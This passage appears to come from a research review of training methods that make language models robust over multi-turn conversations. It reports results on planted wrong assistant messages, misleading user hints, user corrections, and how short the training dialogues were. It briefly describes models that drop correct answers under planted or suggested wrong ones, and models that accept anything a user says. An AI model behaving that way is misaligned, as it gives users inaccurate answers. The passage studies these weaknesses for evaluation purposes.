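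The same model resisted misleading text. Lin and colleagues gave it complete maths problems followed by a planted assistant message with a wrong answer, usually the right number plus one. The untrained model's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0%, while the trained model scored 89.3%. When the wrong answer came as a hint from the user, the untrained model scored 63.1% and the trained model 88.3%. A model can pass both tests by distrusting every suggested answer, so a test with correct suggestions is also needed.

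*Breaking Contextual Inertia* includes problems in which the user corrects wrong values. After training, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on these problems rose from 66.9% to 82.2%. Its accuracy also rose from 56.8% to 79.4% in a format it hadn't trained on, where the user gives all the wrong values piece by piece and then corrects them. All the corrections are valid, so a model that accepted anything the user said would do well.

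These two studies therefore test opposite abilities in different models. Guo and colleagues' stick-or-switch method tests both in the same model. Running it before and after training would show whether the model had become better at telling good suggestions from bad ones or only less likely to change its answer. Zheng and colleagues warn that a stronger hold on the user's requirements could also make harmful requests more persistent, and their tests don't cover refusals.

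### Short dialogues in training

The training conversations were short. SCoRe uses two attempts, RLAAR at most five pieces and the anchor method at most ten. Lin and colleagues limited each conversation to 8,192 tokens, and Zheng and colleagues to 16,384. These lengths are enough for chats like those Huang and colleagues studied, which ran 5 to 10 turns, but far too short for conversations like Allan Brooks's, which ran to a million words.

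Replies in training could also be shorter than in actual use. Zheng and colleagues capped replies in the middle of a conversation at 256 tokens during training and at 2,048 or more during testing. The training replies may therefore have contained fewer of the unfounded assumptions that the training was meant to address.

Training on short conversations doesn't seem to harm the handling of long text. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* tested its models on the Summary task, which spreads tens of thousands of tokens of documents over several turns. After training, three of the four models covered more of the important points, and the fourth, Qwen2.5-7B, fell slightly from 44.6% to 44.1%. But most of that text comes from the user, and a test for drift would need dozens of turns in which the model's own replies make up most of the context.
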